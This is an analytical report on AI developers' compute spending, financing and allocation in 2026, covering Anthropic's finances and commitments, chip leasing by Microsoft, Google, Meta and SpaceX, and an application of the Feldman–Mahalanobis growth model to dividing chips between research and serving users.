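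Revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, after growing 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

If serving still cost 15 cents per dollar of sales, it came to about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a quarter of the compute bill. The true share was higher if customers' requests ran on the expensive short-term chips.

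Slower sales growth makes it less likely that a shortage of chips was still the main limit on revenue. If many customers had been waiting, new capacity should have let Anthropic sell much more. Price cuts do not account for the slowdown, since adding back the $600 million raises growth only from 47% to about 52%. thezvi blames the products, writing that customers disliked several Claude models, that data retention put some of them off another, and that OpenAI's new model was impressive. Anthropic may also have put most of the new capacity into research, which would explain the slowdown without weak demand.

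Over a longer period, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's rise from $433 million in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025 matches that rate. If the fourth quarter of 2026 costs as much as the third, Anthropic will spend about $29 billion in 2026. That is 58% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend, up from about 42% in 2025. Because short-term chips cost more, the gap in chips may have narrowed less than the gap in dollars. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* mentions outside forecasts that give both companies 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity.

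### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, so its buildout consists mostly of long-term contracts. Press reports in autumn 2026 gave very different totals for these contracts because the reports counted different things on different dates.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud contracts in the draft prospectus, over seven to ten years | Asianet Newsable |
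| At least $518 billion | Expected infrastructure spending over a decade, as of September | Observer |
| Over $600 billion | The cloud contracts plus more than $160 billion of Google chips leased through Broadcom | Asianet Newsable |
| About $637 billion | Contracts with named suppliers in the October filing | Kahawatungu |
| About $800 billion | Contracts in the October filing, by the outlet's own addition | Tom's Hardware |
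| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November amendment | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the 10 November amendment | Observer |

The two November totals are the most complete, and nearly all of the money is for compute and infrastructure. But Anthropic could end up paying more or less. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the $895.4 billion leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) explains that it includes about $213.8 billion for arrangements that either carry termination rights or depend on unmet conditions. The total is about $680 billion without those arrangements, and more than $1 trillion if the possible payments are added to the full $895.4 billion.

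The payments will run until 2045, but Anthropic expects nearly half of the spending before the end of 2030. It has $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, about 1.8 times its annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the money pays for Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. Anthropic told investors that this capacity would replace short-term compute at a lower cost as it comes into use.

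### Who pays for the buildout

Anthropic had plenty of money when it was short of chips. At the end of June 2026 it still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of the money it had ever raised. Extra sales in the first half of the year would therefore have bought little extra compute right away, which weakened the case for moving chips from research to serving customers. Sales mattered more for the contracts Anthropic could sign for later years, because suppliers and lenders need to believe it will be able to pay.

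Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studies how lenders came to take that risk. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American infrastructure. By August 2026 Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before revenue jumped. The largest part pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A company set up for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders can claim the chips if the payments stop.

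Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips are used, has agreed to cover lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Of the guaranteed debt, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion of debt has no such guarantee and pays 8.5%. Broadcom's support explains only part of the 2.75-point gap, because the guaranteed lenders are also first in line for repayment. Five data-centre projects raised a further $15.2 billion in a similar way. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, will rent the sites for Anthropic's use, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

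These deals are the basis for Epoch AI's view that financing is not the immediate limit on compute growth, at least while suppliers carry some of the risk. Later events support this view. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* puts borrowing for Anthropic's chip leases at $71 billion in two months. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares at $83, above the range it had set nine days earlier. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Another $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. All six supply chips, chip manufacturing or cloud services, so Anthropic's growth increases their own sales.

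Nearly all of this evidence comes from a period of very fast growth. Lenders and suppliers were betting that the growth would last, and they might all become cautious at once if it stopped. In October, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) already described a worldwide fall in technology shares and growing doubts about debt-funded AI spending. According to Epoch AI, later deals will become larger and cheaper only if the first ones perform as expected.

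### If revenue growth slows

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the payments due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic can cover them in the short run. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and was due to receive about $79.4 billion from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. With the $26 billion from its business partners, that makes about $237 billion, enough for more than three years of payments at the 2027 level.

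But the payments will rise after that. If Anthropic spends nearly half of its commitments by the end of 2030, its payments from late 2027 onwards will average roughly $115 billion a year. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. To keep to that share, it would need revenue of about $210 billion a year, roughly three times the third-quarter rate. It would reach that level in less than a year if revenue grew 47% a quarter, or in about three years at 10% a quarter. Understanding AI (2026) likewise estimates that Anthropic's revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its commitments.

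That target is modest compared with recent years. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). But Understanding AI says demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be close to saturation. Anthropic warns investors that its growth may slow and that it may need new financing sooner than expected.

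If sales are lower than expected, Anthropic will still owe most of the money it has committed, including about $250 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft for cloud capacity. It could cancel some of the contracts that allow it, cut prices so that customers use the spare capacity, or use that capacity for research funded from its reserves.

The fourth quarter of 2026 will give the first indication of whether growth has recovered. thezvi expects a strong quarter because he considers Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, clearly the best model available. When the shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. If Anthropic slows its training to keep that promise, most of its compute payments will still be due, and it will need other uses for the chips.

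## Companies that also rent out their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX own most of theirs, so they can use a chip for research, run their own products on it, or rent it to another company, possibly a rival. Renting out a chip brings in predictable income and leaves the customer to find a profitable use for it, but the owner gives up control, sometimes for years. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors on a January 2026 call that customers had already contracted to use many of the chips it was buying for most of their useful life (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft can't move those chips to research if its priorities change.

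### Microsoft

Microsoft has been short of chips for its Azure cloud customers, its Copilot assistants for office workers and programmers, and the team that builds its own models. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that chief executive Satya Nadella told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft was turning some cloud business away, because he didn't want demand concentrated in one service and wanted to fund the company's own research.

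Three months later, investors worried that Microsoft's spending was rising faster than Azure's sales. Hood replied that Microsoft uses new chips first to cover the growing use of its Copilot products, then to supply its research teams, and gives Azure the remainder. She said that if Azure had received all the GPUs (the main type of AI chip) that came online between July and December 2025, its growth rate "would have been over 40". Azure's reported growth was 39%, or 38% without currency movements.

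Hood gave only a minimum, since "over 40" could mean 41% or 45%. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up 41%, so one percentage point of quarterly growth was worth roughly $180 million at the time of her remark. Growth of 45% would have added about $1.1 billion to the quarter's sales. Chips that came online in December had only a few weeks to bring in revenue that quarter, so diverting them would cost Azure more over a full year.

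The remark doesn't show how much went to research either, because some of the chips ran Copilot, which also earns money. Microsoft had 15 million paid seats for its main office Copilot in January and over 30 million by July. Its operating expenses, which include research compute, salaries and other costs, rose 5% in the quarter to December and 10% in the quarter to June. Microsoft named research compute as a cause both times, and spending on it may have grown much faster than the total.

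### Google and Meta

According to Epoch AI, Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that she expected just over half to go there in 2026. She did not say whether she was measuring power, dollars or computing speed.

The other half is not all research. It also runs Google's free chatbot, its search engine and its advertising systems. Some of the Cloud half, meanwhile, runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. To estimate how much compute goes to Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, Epoch AI had to guess its share of each half:

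0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

That comes to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 3.4 million in operation, though the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The estimate includes running Gemini for users. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research that DeepMind's research alone used around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 30% of Google's working chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, put the share used for DeepMind's training at about 40%. The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's, because it would leave only a tenth of Google's compute for all its consumer AI and advertising.

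Google is adding capacity quickly. In February 2026, Alphabet said it planned $175 billion to $185 billion in capital spending for the year, which chief executive Sundar Pichai justified partly by customer demand (*2025 Q4 Earnings Call*). Pichai later reported that cloud revenue was up 82% in the second quarter (*Q2 2026 earnings call*).

Apart from research, Meta has mainly used its compute for its own advertising business. It uses large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements each person sees, and better choices directly increase its revenue. Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to this core business, but that allows for a wide range of splits. In an example from Epoch AI, 30% of capital spending goes to things other than AI. The core business could then reach a 51% majority by combining that 30% with 21% for AI for recommendations,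 which would be less than a third of Meta's AI spending.

Later in 2025 Meta hired many researchers, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them more compute per person than any rival offered. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI lab, used about half of Meta's working chips at the end of the year, with a range from a third to four-fifths. Meta also signed contracts to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and two smaller cloud companies, worth perhaps $7 billion to $8 billion a year at full scale. Renting chips let it expand the lab without taking as many from advertising. Epoch AI thinks Meta may have begun selling capacity in 2026.

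### SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic

SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and which Epoch AI now calls SpaceXAI. Most of its chips are in two data-centre complexes near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months while the capacity came online, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

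SpaceX has since agreed to rent chips to Google and to Reflection AI, a start-up that builds models. Dividing each fee by the computing capacity rented gives a rough price per unit.

| Customer | Capacity, in H100-equivalents | Fee per month | Price per H100-equivalent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 280,000 in Colossus 1, plus an unknown part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion | at most $6.10 |
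| Google, from October 2026 | about 280,000 | $0.92 billion | about $4.50 |
| Reflection AI | not public | $0.15 billion | unknown |

The capacities are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for Google assumes that its 110,000 GPUs are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. In August 2025, three-year rentals cost $1.30 to $1.60 on the same measure. Even after a 30% rise in 2026, the going rate would be about $2.10, less than half of what Google agreed to pay. The short notice period may explain part of Anthropic's price. If Anthropic classes the lease as a short-term commitment, its $3.75 billion fee for the third quarter of 2026 would be three-quarters of the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute.

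SpaceX showed by renting these chips out that it valued using them for its own research at less than the fee. The difference may be large, because Anthropic competes with Grok and the fee also had to cover any harm from strengthening a rival. The same chips could easily be worth more to Anthropic, which earned $6.84 for each dollar of its cost of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it had customers waiting, it could pay three times the usual rent and still take in more than $2 for each dollar it spent on serving them.

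SpaceX kept the larger part of its fleet, so the lease does not mean that it considers research a poor use of compute in general. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If Anthropic took only Colossus 1, about 1.1 million would remain for SpaceXAI, well above the roughly 0.6 million that the lab used at the end of 2025. Google's lease would reduce the total to about 0.8 million, but Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027. The leases therefore slowed the growth of SpaceX's research capacity without shrinking it below its 2025 level.

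Rent can also pay for later research, as sales to customers do, without the lab needing a popular product of its own. At $4.50 an hour, Google's fee for one H100-equivalent would cover two at the $2.10 rate, if any were available on those terms. SpaceX may have had another motive, because it was preparing to sell shares in May 2026 and a customer paying $15 billion a year would have appealed to investors.

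SpaceX can take the chips back with 90 days' notice, so its decision to rent them out may reflect only what they were worth to it in 2026. Anthropic depends on a competitor for capacity equal to nearly a quarter of the compute it had at the end of 2025.

### Is demand for tokens outgrowing supply?

Nobody publishes how many tokens customers wanted but couldn't get, so the evidence of unmet demand is indirect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Google's deal with SpaceX also suggests unmet demand. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips cost it less than $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, yet Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $4.50 for more.

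Sales figures also suggest a shortage. In July, The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Azure just crossed $100bn a year* reported that Microsoft had been rationing chips between Azure, Copilot and research. Hood told investors that month that demand exceeded supply, and that when engineers freed capacity or installed chips early, Microsoft sold the extra capacity within the quarter. Azure's growth rose from 39% in the quarter to December to 43% in the quarter to June. It reached 48% in the September quarter, on revenue of $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The analyst Dan Ives concluded that demand had filled the new capacity, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*. Some of that demand may have moved between suppliers, since Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the same quarter even though it too had added capacity.

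Foundry is Microsoft's service for building applications on AI models. The number of its customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year quadrupled in the year to June 2026, while Microsoft expects to double its total capacity in two years. But better software can let a company supply many more tokens without a matching increase in chips. Microsoft says that in the first part of 2026 it quadrupled the amount of work its Copilot workloads get through on the same hardware.

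Labs rent chips for research as well as for serving users, so chips can be scarce without users running short of tokens. Paying customers accounted for only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so its purchases could push up chip prices even if those customers had all the tokens they wanted. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in contracted future sales that Microsoft reported in January. In July, Microsoft said that all of the quarter's growth in that backlog came from customers other than frontier AI developers.

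Executives also have a reason to stress shortages, because their investors fear overbuilding. Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Alphabet's spending exceeded its incoming cash by $9.1 billion, so money could limit supply even if customers want more. The evidence for a chip shortage in 2026 is strong, but it does not show how much of it came from users and how much from research.

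### Who uses the world's AI compute

The five leading developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, Epoch AI started with cumulative chip sales, which came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some of those chips were still in storage or awaiting installation. About 16 million were working at the end of the year if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

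Epoch AI then estimated each developer's capacity from power disclosures, financial filings and studies of data centres. It published updated figures in September 2026. The last column shows those figures divided by 16 million.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | 10% |
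| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

With a two-quarter delay, the same 6.1 million would be just over half of the total. But the longer delay would also mean fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were working, which brings the five labs' share back to just under half. Counting the chips on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers could add up to 5 percentage points. The five labs therefore probably had less than half, but this is not certain.

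Epoch AI has not worked out how the other users divide the remainder. It lists smaller language model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and those working on AI for images, video, biology, robotics and recommendations. Google's and Meta's own figures give some idea of the scale, with about 2.7 million H100-equivalents of their working chips outside their AI labs, though Google rented some of those to Anthropic.

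OpenAI and Anthropic may take up much of this remainder. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they could no longer expand their research by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They would need faster chip production, which Epoch AI thinks would require capital spending to more than double every year from a base of about $1 trillion.

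### Why inference can take most compute worldwide but not in the labs

Inference could take most of the world's AI compute even if the leading labs use most of theirs for research. Suppose the five labs hold 38% of the world's AI compute and use 40% of their share for inference, which is close to the 2025 estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their inference then takes about 15% of the world total. Inference would take more than half of the total if everyone else used more than about 56% of their compute for it. That is plausible, since most companies use AI without developing frontier models, and using a model to select recommendations or advertisements is inference.

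Cloud companies' accounts can also be misleading. When Anthropic trains a model on Google's chips, that work counts toward the half of Google's compute that goes to Cloud, and Microsoft likewise records a sale when OpenAI runs experiments on Azure. Treating all cloud sales as inference for users therefore counts some of the labs' research as serving.

If the labs' share of world compute grows, the two figures will have to get closer. For example, if OpenAI and Anthropic reached 80% of world compute and still used 60% of their own for research, inference could take at most 52% of the world total, even if everyone else used all of theirs for inference.

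## The Feldman–Mahalanobis model: machines that make machines

A developer that divides its compute between serving users and research faces a choice that economists studied long before AI. Governments of poor countries had to decide how much of their steel and machinery to use for making more machinery. Making more machinery meant producing less cloth and fewer shoes at first, but being able to produce much more of both later.

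Grigory Feldman, an engineer at the Soviet state planning commission, turned this choice into a mathematical model in 1928. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis independently developed nearly the same model, published it in *Some observations on the process of growth of national income* (1953), and used it to design India's Second Five Year Plan. Few Western economists knew of Feldman's work until the American economist Evsey Domar restated it in 1957.

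### Two sectors and one choice

In the model, a capital-goods sector makes machines and other equipment, and a consumer-goods sector makes what people use. In *National Income and Its Growth*, Feldman (1928) defined the consumer-goods sector to include everything that keeps consumption at its present level, such as growing cotton and spinning yarn for cloth, and replacing worn-out looms. His capital-goods sector covers only equipment that expands production or replaces obsolete machines. Without it, the consumer-goods sector could produce the same amount every year but could not increase its output.

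Equipment stays in the sector where the planner installs it. Feldman pointed out that nobody can build a rolling mill with a loom or make cloth in a rolling mill. New equipment can go to either sector, so the planner's main choice is how to divide each year's new machines. In the simplest version, each sector produces a fixed annual amount per unit of capital, and there are always enough workers. The economy is also closed, meaning it does not trade with or borrow from other countries.

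The best-known growth model of the 1940s, which Roy Harrod and Domar developed separately, has only one kind of output. People can consume or invest any unit of it, so growth depends on how much they save. In Feldman's model, they can invest only as many machines as the capital-goods sector makes. Domar stressed this difference when he restated the model. If the capital-goods sector is small, people may be willing to save more, but the extra saving cannot become investment.

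### How investment and consumption grow

Investment, I, is the yearly output of the capital-goods sector, and consumption, C, is the yearly output of the consumer sector. A share λ of new machines goes back to the capital-goods sector. Yearly output per unit of capital is a in the capital-goods sector and b in the consumer sector.

Each year the capital-goods sector receives λI of new machines. Each unit of capital there produces a units of machines a year, so the sector's output rises by a × λ × I. Dividing that increase by I gives

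growth rate of investment = λ × a

The consumer sector receives the remaining (1 − λ)I, and its output rises by b × (1 − λ) × I. Both increases are proportional to I, so whenever investment rises by one unit, consumption rises by b(1 − λ) ÷ (aλ) units. If growth is continuous, then after t years

I(t) = I₀ × e^(λat)

C(t) = C₀ + [b(1 − λ) ÷ (aλ)] × (I(t) − I₀)

where I₀ and C₀ are the starting values and e is about 2.718. Katano, in *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model*, solves the same equations in yearly steps, with (1 + λa)^t in place of the exponential.

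The consumer sector's productivity, b, has no effect on the growth rate of investment. A country that doubles the output of each loom gets more cloth, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. Consumption growth also eventually approaches λa, because the starting level of consumption matters less as investment grows.

Growth can never exceed a, because λ cannot exceed 1. If λ is 1, investment grows at the rate a and consumption never rises. Feldman thought such production for its own sake made sense only for a time, as preparation for faster growth in consumption.

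### Shares of 0.3 and 0.7

Suppose that a and b are both 0.5 a year, that machines never wear out, and that the economy starts with investment of 20 and consumption of 80. With λ = 0.3, investment grows at 15% a year and consumption rises by 2.33 units for each extra unit of investment. With λ = 0.7, investment grows at 35% a year but consumption rises by only 0.43 units.

| Year | Investment, λ = 0.3 | Investment, λ = 0.7 | Consumption, λ = 0.3 | Consumption, λ = 0.7 |
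|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 27 | 40 | 96 | 89 |
| 4 | 36 | 81 | 118 | 106 |
| 6.7 | 55 | 209 | 161 | 161 |
| 8 | 66 | 329 | 188 | 212 |
| 10 | 90 | 662 | 242 | 355 |

The country with the higher share consumes less until about year 6.7. Its shortfall is largest soon after year 4, at about 12 units, or a tenth of what the other country consumes. By year 10 it consumes nearly 50% more than the other. Its total consumption since the start catches up at about year 9. With Katano's yearly steps, growth compounds more slowly, and yearly consumption catches up just before year 9 instead of at year 6.7.

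The higher share doesn't reduce consumption below its starting level, because the old looms stay where they are. People give up only the increase they could have had. Katano also shows that the fraction of income the country invests converges on a fixed value, which is λ when a and b are equal, as they are here. Both countries start by investing 20% of their income, and over time one approaches 30% and the other 70%.

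### How the planners used the model

In *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth of the Quantities*, the second half of his article, Feldman concluded that the quickest way to raise growth was to use existing equipment better, first in the consumer sector and then in the capital-goods sector. He thought planners should enlarge the capital-goods sector relative to the consumer sector only after that.

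He supported this order with rough estimates of the extra capital needed to raise consumption growth from 8.1% to about 16% a year. Better use of consumer-sector equipment would take an amount equal to 1.6% of that sector's stock, mostly materials and inventories to keep the machines running. Doubling the output of existing capital-goods equipment would take 4%, and enlarging the capital-goods sector enough to have the same effect would take about 30%. These figures make the first option look better than it is, because a gain in consumer-sector efficiency raises growth only in the year it happens. To keep growth at 16%, a planner would need another gain every year, while a larger capital-goods sector keeps growth high without further changes.

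Feldman thought the Soviet Union had plenty of such gains left. He calculated that its output per unit of capital rose from 0.53 in 1924/25 to 0.69 in 1927/28, and he did not consider 1.5 impossible. He acknowledged that American industry had shown no tendency to improve on this measure. The 1965 article *From Fel'dman to Mahalanobis in Economic Planning* rates Feldman's model above Mahalanobis's partly because it allows for better use of existing equipment.

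Mahalanobis put more weight on the share itself. *Statistical tools and techniques in perspective planning in India* (Mahalanobis, 1965) describes how he estimated the output ratios and then chose the shares that would let national income grow at about 5% a year. He also estimated how much capital each new worker would need, so that the plan covered employment as well as income.

In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the conference volume that contains this paper, Mahalanobis compared the model with results under the Second Plan. With 36% of investment going to capital goods, a of 0.11 and b of 0.53, the formula gives a national income of 129.7 billion rupees for 1960–61. The actual figure was 130.1 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he used the values that the economy achieved during those years. Putting the realised output per unit of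 investment into the formula will give something close to the realised output.

### Objections and replies

Critics have first attacked the model's assumption of a closed economy, since a country that exports cloth can buy machines instead of making them. Feldman knew this, and showed that with free trade a planner can choose almost any division between the sectors, as long as people can still consume the minimum they need, and should export whatever the country makes most efficiently. He kept the closed model because he expected the Soviet Union to develop under "capitalist encirclement". Mahalanobis kept it because India did not have enough foreign currency to keep importing machinery. Both reasons are specific to a country and a time, and neither justifies the assumption for a country with healthy exports.

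The fixed output ratios are also doubtful. According to Katano, Mahalanobis used 0.20 for a, but the value achieved under the Second Plan was 0.11. Mahalanobis warned that planners had changed the targets too much for a strict comparison, but an error of this size might change whether a government is willing to wait for the higher share to pay off. The wait is inversely proportional to a and does not depend on b. For shares of 0.3 and 0.7, it is 6.7 years when a is 0.5, about 17 years when a is 0.20, and about 30 years when a is 0.11.

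Mahalanobis replied that any other method would also rely on uncertain estimates. He added that for the Third Plan the formula gave an income of 188.9 billion rupees, close to the 190.0 billion that planners had worked out sector by sector. The two figures probably drew on some of the same assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence for either. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), a set of lecture notes, defends the model more narrowly, arguing that treating the sectors as separate, each with its own fixed ratio, makes some sense early in a country's development, when the sectors differ greatly and have few links with each other.

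According to Katano, the most important criticism came from the economists Shigeto Tsuru and Amartya Sen, who objected that the model has no demand side. It contains what factories can produce, but nothing about whether people want to buy consumer goods or are willing to save. Katano replied by adding a saving function to the equations. He found that the growth path stays the same, provided that people save a particular fraction of each extra unit of income:

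λa ÷ [λa + (1 − λ)b]

In the example with λ = 0.7, people who began by saving 20% of their income must save 70% of every increase. Katano's reply therefore turns the objection into a condition the country must meet. A planner can perhaps force people to meet it, for instance through taxes. For a market economy, *Decisions on Investment Allocation in the Post-Keynesian Growth* instead treats the share as the result of people's decisions to save and invest.

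The model also doesn't show whether waiting is worthwhile. It gives the date when consumption catches up, but people may be too poor to wait. In a discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a participant pointed out that a country building a fertiliser plant has to import fertiliser, and perhaps grain, until the plant opens, and doubted that Mahalanobis had counted this cost. Mahalanobis answered that India could not wait indefinitely for a true optimum, and that it was already importing food because people were hungry. His plan also expanded cottage industries, which could make consumer goods with small tools and little capital while heavy industry grew.

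His answer explains why India acted without an optimum, but it does not show that he chose a good share. That depends on how much people value later consumption compared with consumption now. Suppose a planner discounts future consumption at a fixed yearly rate and adds it up over all future years. In the example, shares of 0.3 and 0.7 give equal totals when the discount rate is 50%, equal to a. At lower rates the planner should prefer 0.7, and at higher rates 0.3. Few governments would discount the future at close to 50% a year, so this calculation favours very high shares. But apart from the discounting, it counts an extra shirt for a rich descendant the same as one for a poor person today, and it assumes that the output ratios never change.

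### The same choice with chips

None of these economists wrote about AI, and the comparison here is this report's own. A developer's chips correspond to the economy's machines. Research and buildout correspond to the capital-goods sector, because they raise what the developer can do later, and serving users corresponds to the consumer sector. The nearest equivalent of λ is the share of new chips the developer gives to research.

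| In the model | For an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-goods sector | Research and buildout | Research makes chips more productive, and other firms make the chips |
| Consumer-goods sector | Serving users | Serving earns money for more chips |
| Equipment stays in its sector | Chips already in use | A developer can move most of its chips |
| Closed economy | A developer's own resources | Investors and lenders supply much of the money |

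The comparison explains why a developer might accept a low serving share while customers are waiting. It also fits the rise in Anthropic's research share, since the company gave research a larger share of its new compute than of its old compute. Katano's invested fraction rises for the same reason. But any average moves towards the value of what is added to it, so this pattern doesn't test the model.

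### Chips can move

A developer can reassign a chip from serving to training far more easily than a country can turn a loom into a rolling mill. When existing capital can move, the initial sacrifice is larger but the gain comes sooner. In the example, the economy starts with 200 units of capital, 160 of them in the consumer sector. If all of it could move, a planner who wanted 70% in capital goods would immediately cut consumption from 80 to 30, and one who wanted 30% would cut it to 70. Consumption under the 70% plan would overtake consumption under the 30% plan after 4.2 years, instead of the 6.7 years it takes when capital can't move.

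The planner could also switch back to consumer goods. Moving all the capital there after ten years at 70% would yield about 3,300 units of consumption a year, compared with about 450 after ten years at 30%. So when capital can move, the important decision is when to stop building. Choosing the best time is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a path over time.

Some chips can't be moved so easily. Those that Microsoft has promised to customers for most of their useful life are closer to Feldman's looms. The chips SpaceX rents to Anthropic fall somewhere in between, because SpaceX can take them back with 90 days' notice.

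### Serving as an export industry

In the closed model, the consumer sector contributes nothing to growth, but a developer that serves paying customers can spend the revenue on more chips. Feldman's section on trade therefore fits AI developers better than his main model does. A country can sell cloth abroad and buy looms with the proceeds, much as a developer can rent chips with its revenue from users. Feldman added that foreign markets might not absorb everything a country wants to sell, and a developer can likewise run out of willing customers.

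Serving is a developer's machine-making sector when a lack of money limits how many chips it can get. If chips are scarce and the developer has plenty of money, research is the machine-making sector instead. The two sectors can therefore switch roles as conditions change, which never happens in Feldman's closed economy.

The final goal also differs. In the model it is consumption, whereas a developer serves customers partly as a means to profit or to more capable AI. For users, the situation looks more like the model, because they get the answers now and have to wait when a developer keeps chips for research.

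### Money from outside

Feldman's country can invest only the machines it makes, but a developer can also use outside funding. In the example, suppose foreigners give the country as many machines each year as it makes. With λ = 0.3, investment then grows at 30% a year instead of 15%, not far below the 35% the country could reach alone with λ = 0.7, and the consumer sector also receives twice as many machines. A developer with ample outside funding can therefore serve many users and still grow quickly.

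The country in the example would, however, have to repay investors later by exporting machines or consumer goods. If growth disappoints, those payments would come out of consumption or investment when the country already has less of both than it planned.

### Other firms make the chips

A developer's chips do not make more chips, so the developer depends on suppliers such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. A developer can influence these companies by ordering early or paying more, but it cannot set the share of their output that goes to new factories. In the model's terms, a developer that adds compute is buying machines from a capital-goods sector that someone else controls.

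Domar's point about wasted saving applies here. Anthropic had plenty of cash in early 2026 but was short of chips, and it later got more compute only by paying a premium for short-term capacity. But when one developer rents capacity at short notice, others cannot use it, so developers cannot all expand this way at once.

The model's assumption of a closed economy fits the whole world better than it fits any one company. The world cannot import chips, so its compute cannot grow faster than its chip industry can expand, just as Feldman's economy cannot grow faster than *a*. In this version of the model, the capital-goods sector is the chip factories and the firms that equip them, while research and serving both use the chips. Devoting a high share of compute to research speeds up chip production only if it leads to more orders for factories, or if AI systems become useful in designing chips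 and running the plants.

### Research is not quite a machine

Feldman showed that, for small changes, the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of capital plus the growth rate of its effectiveness. Effective compute works the same way, with buildout affecting the number of chips and research affecting what each chip can do. If a developer's number of chips grows by 10% and their efficiency by 5%, its effective compute grows by about 15%.

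A better algorithm can improve every chip a developer has, whereas a new machine adds capacity in only one place. Adding chips therefore raises the return on research. The model's fixed ratios also describe research poorly, because a year of experiments may produce a breakthrough or nothing, and later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Rivals can also copy an algorithm.

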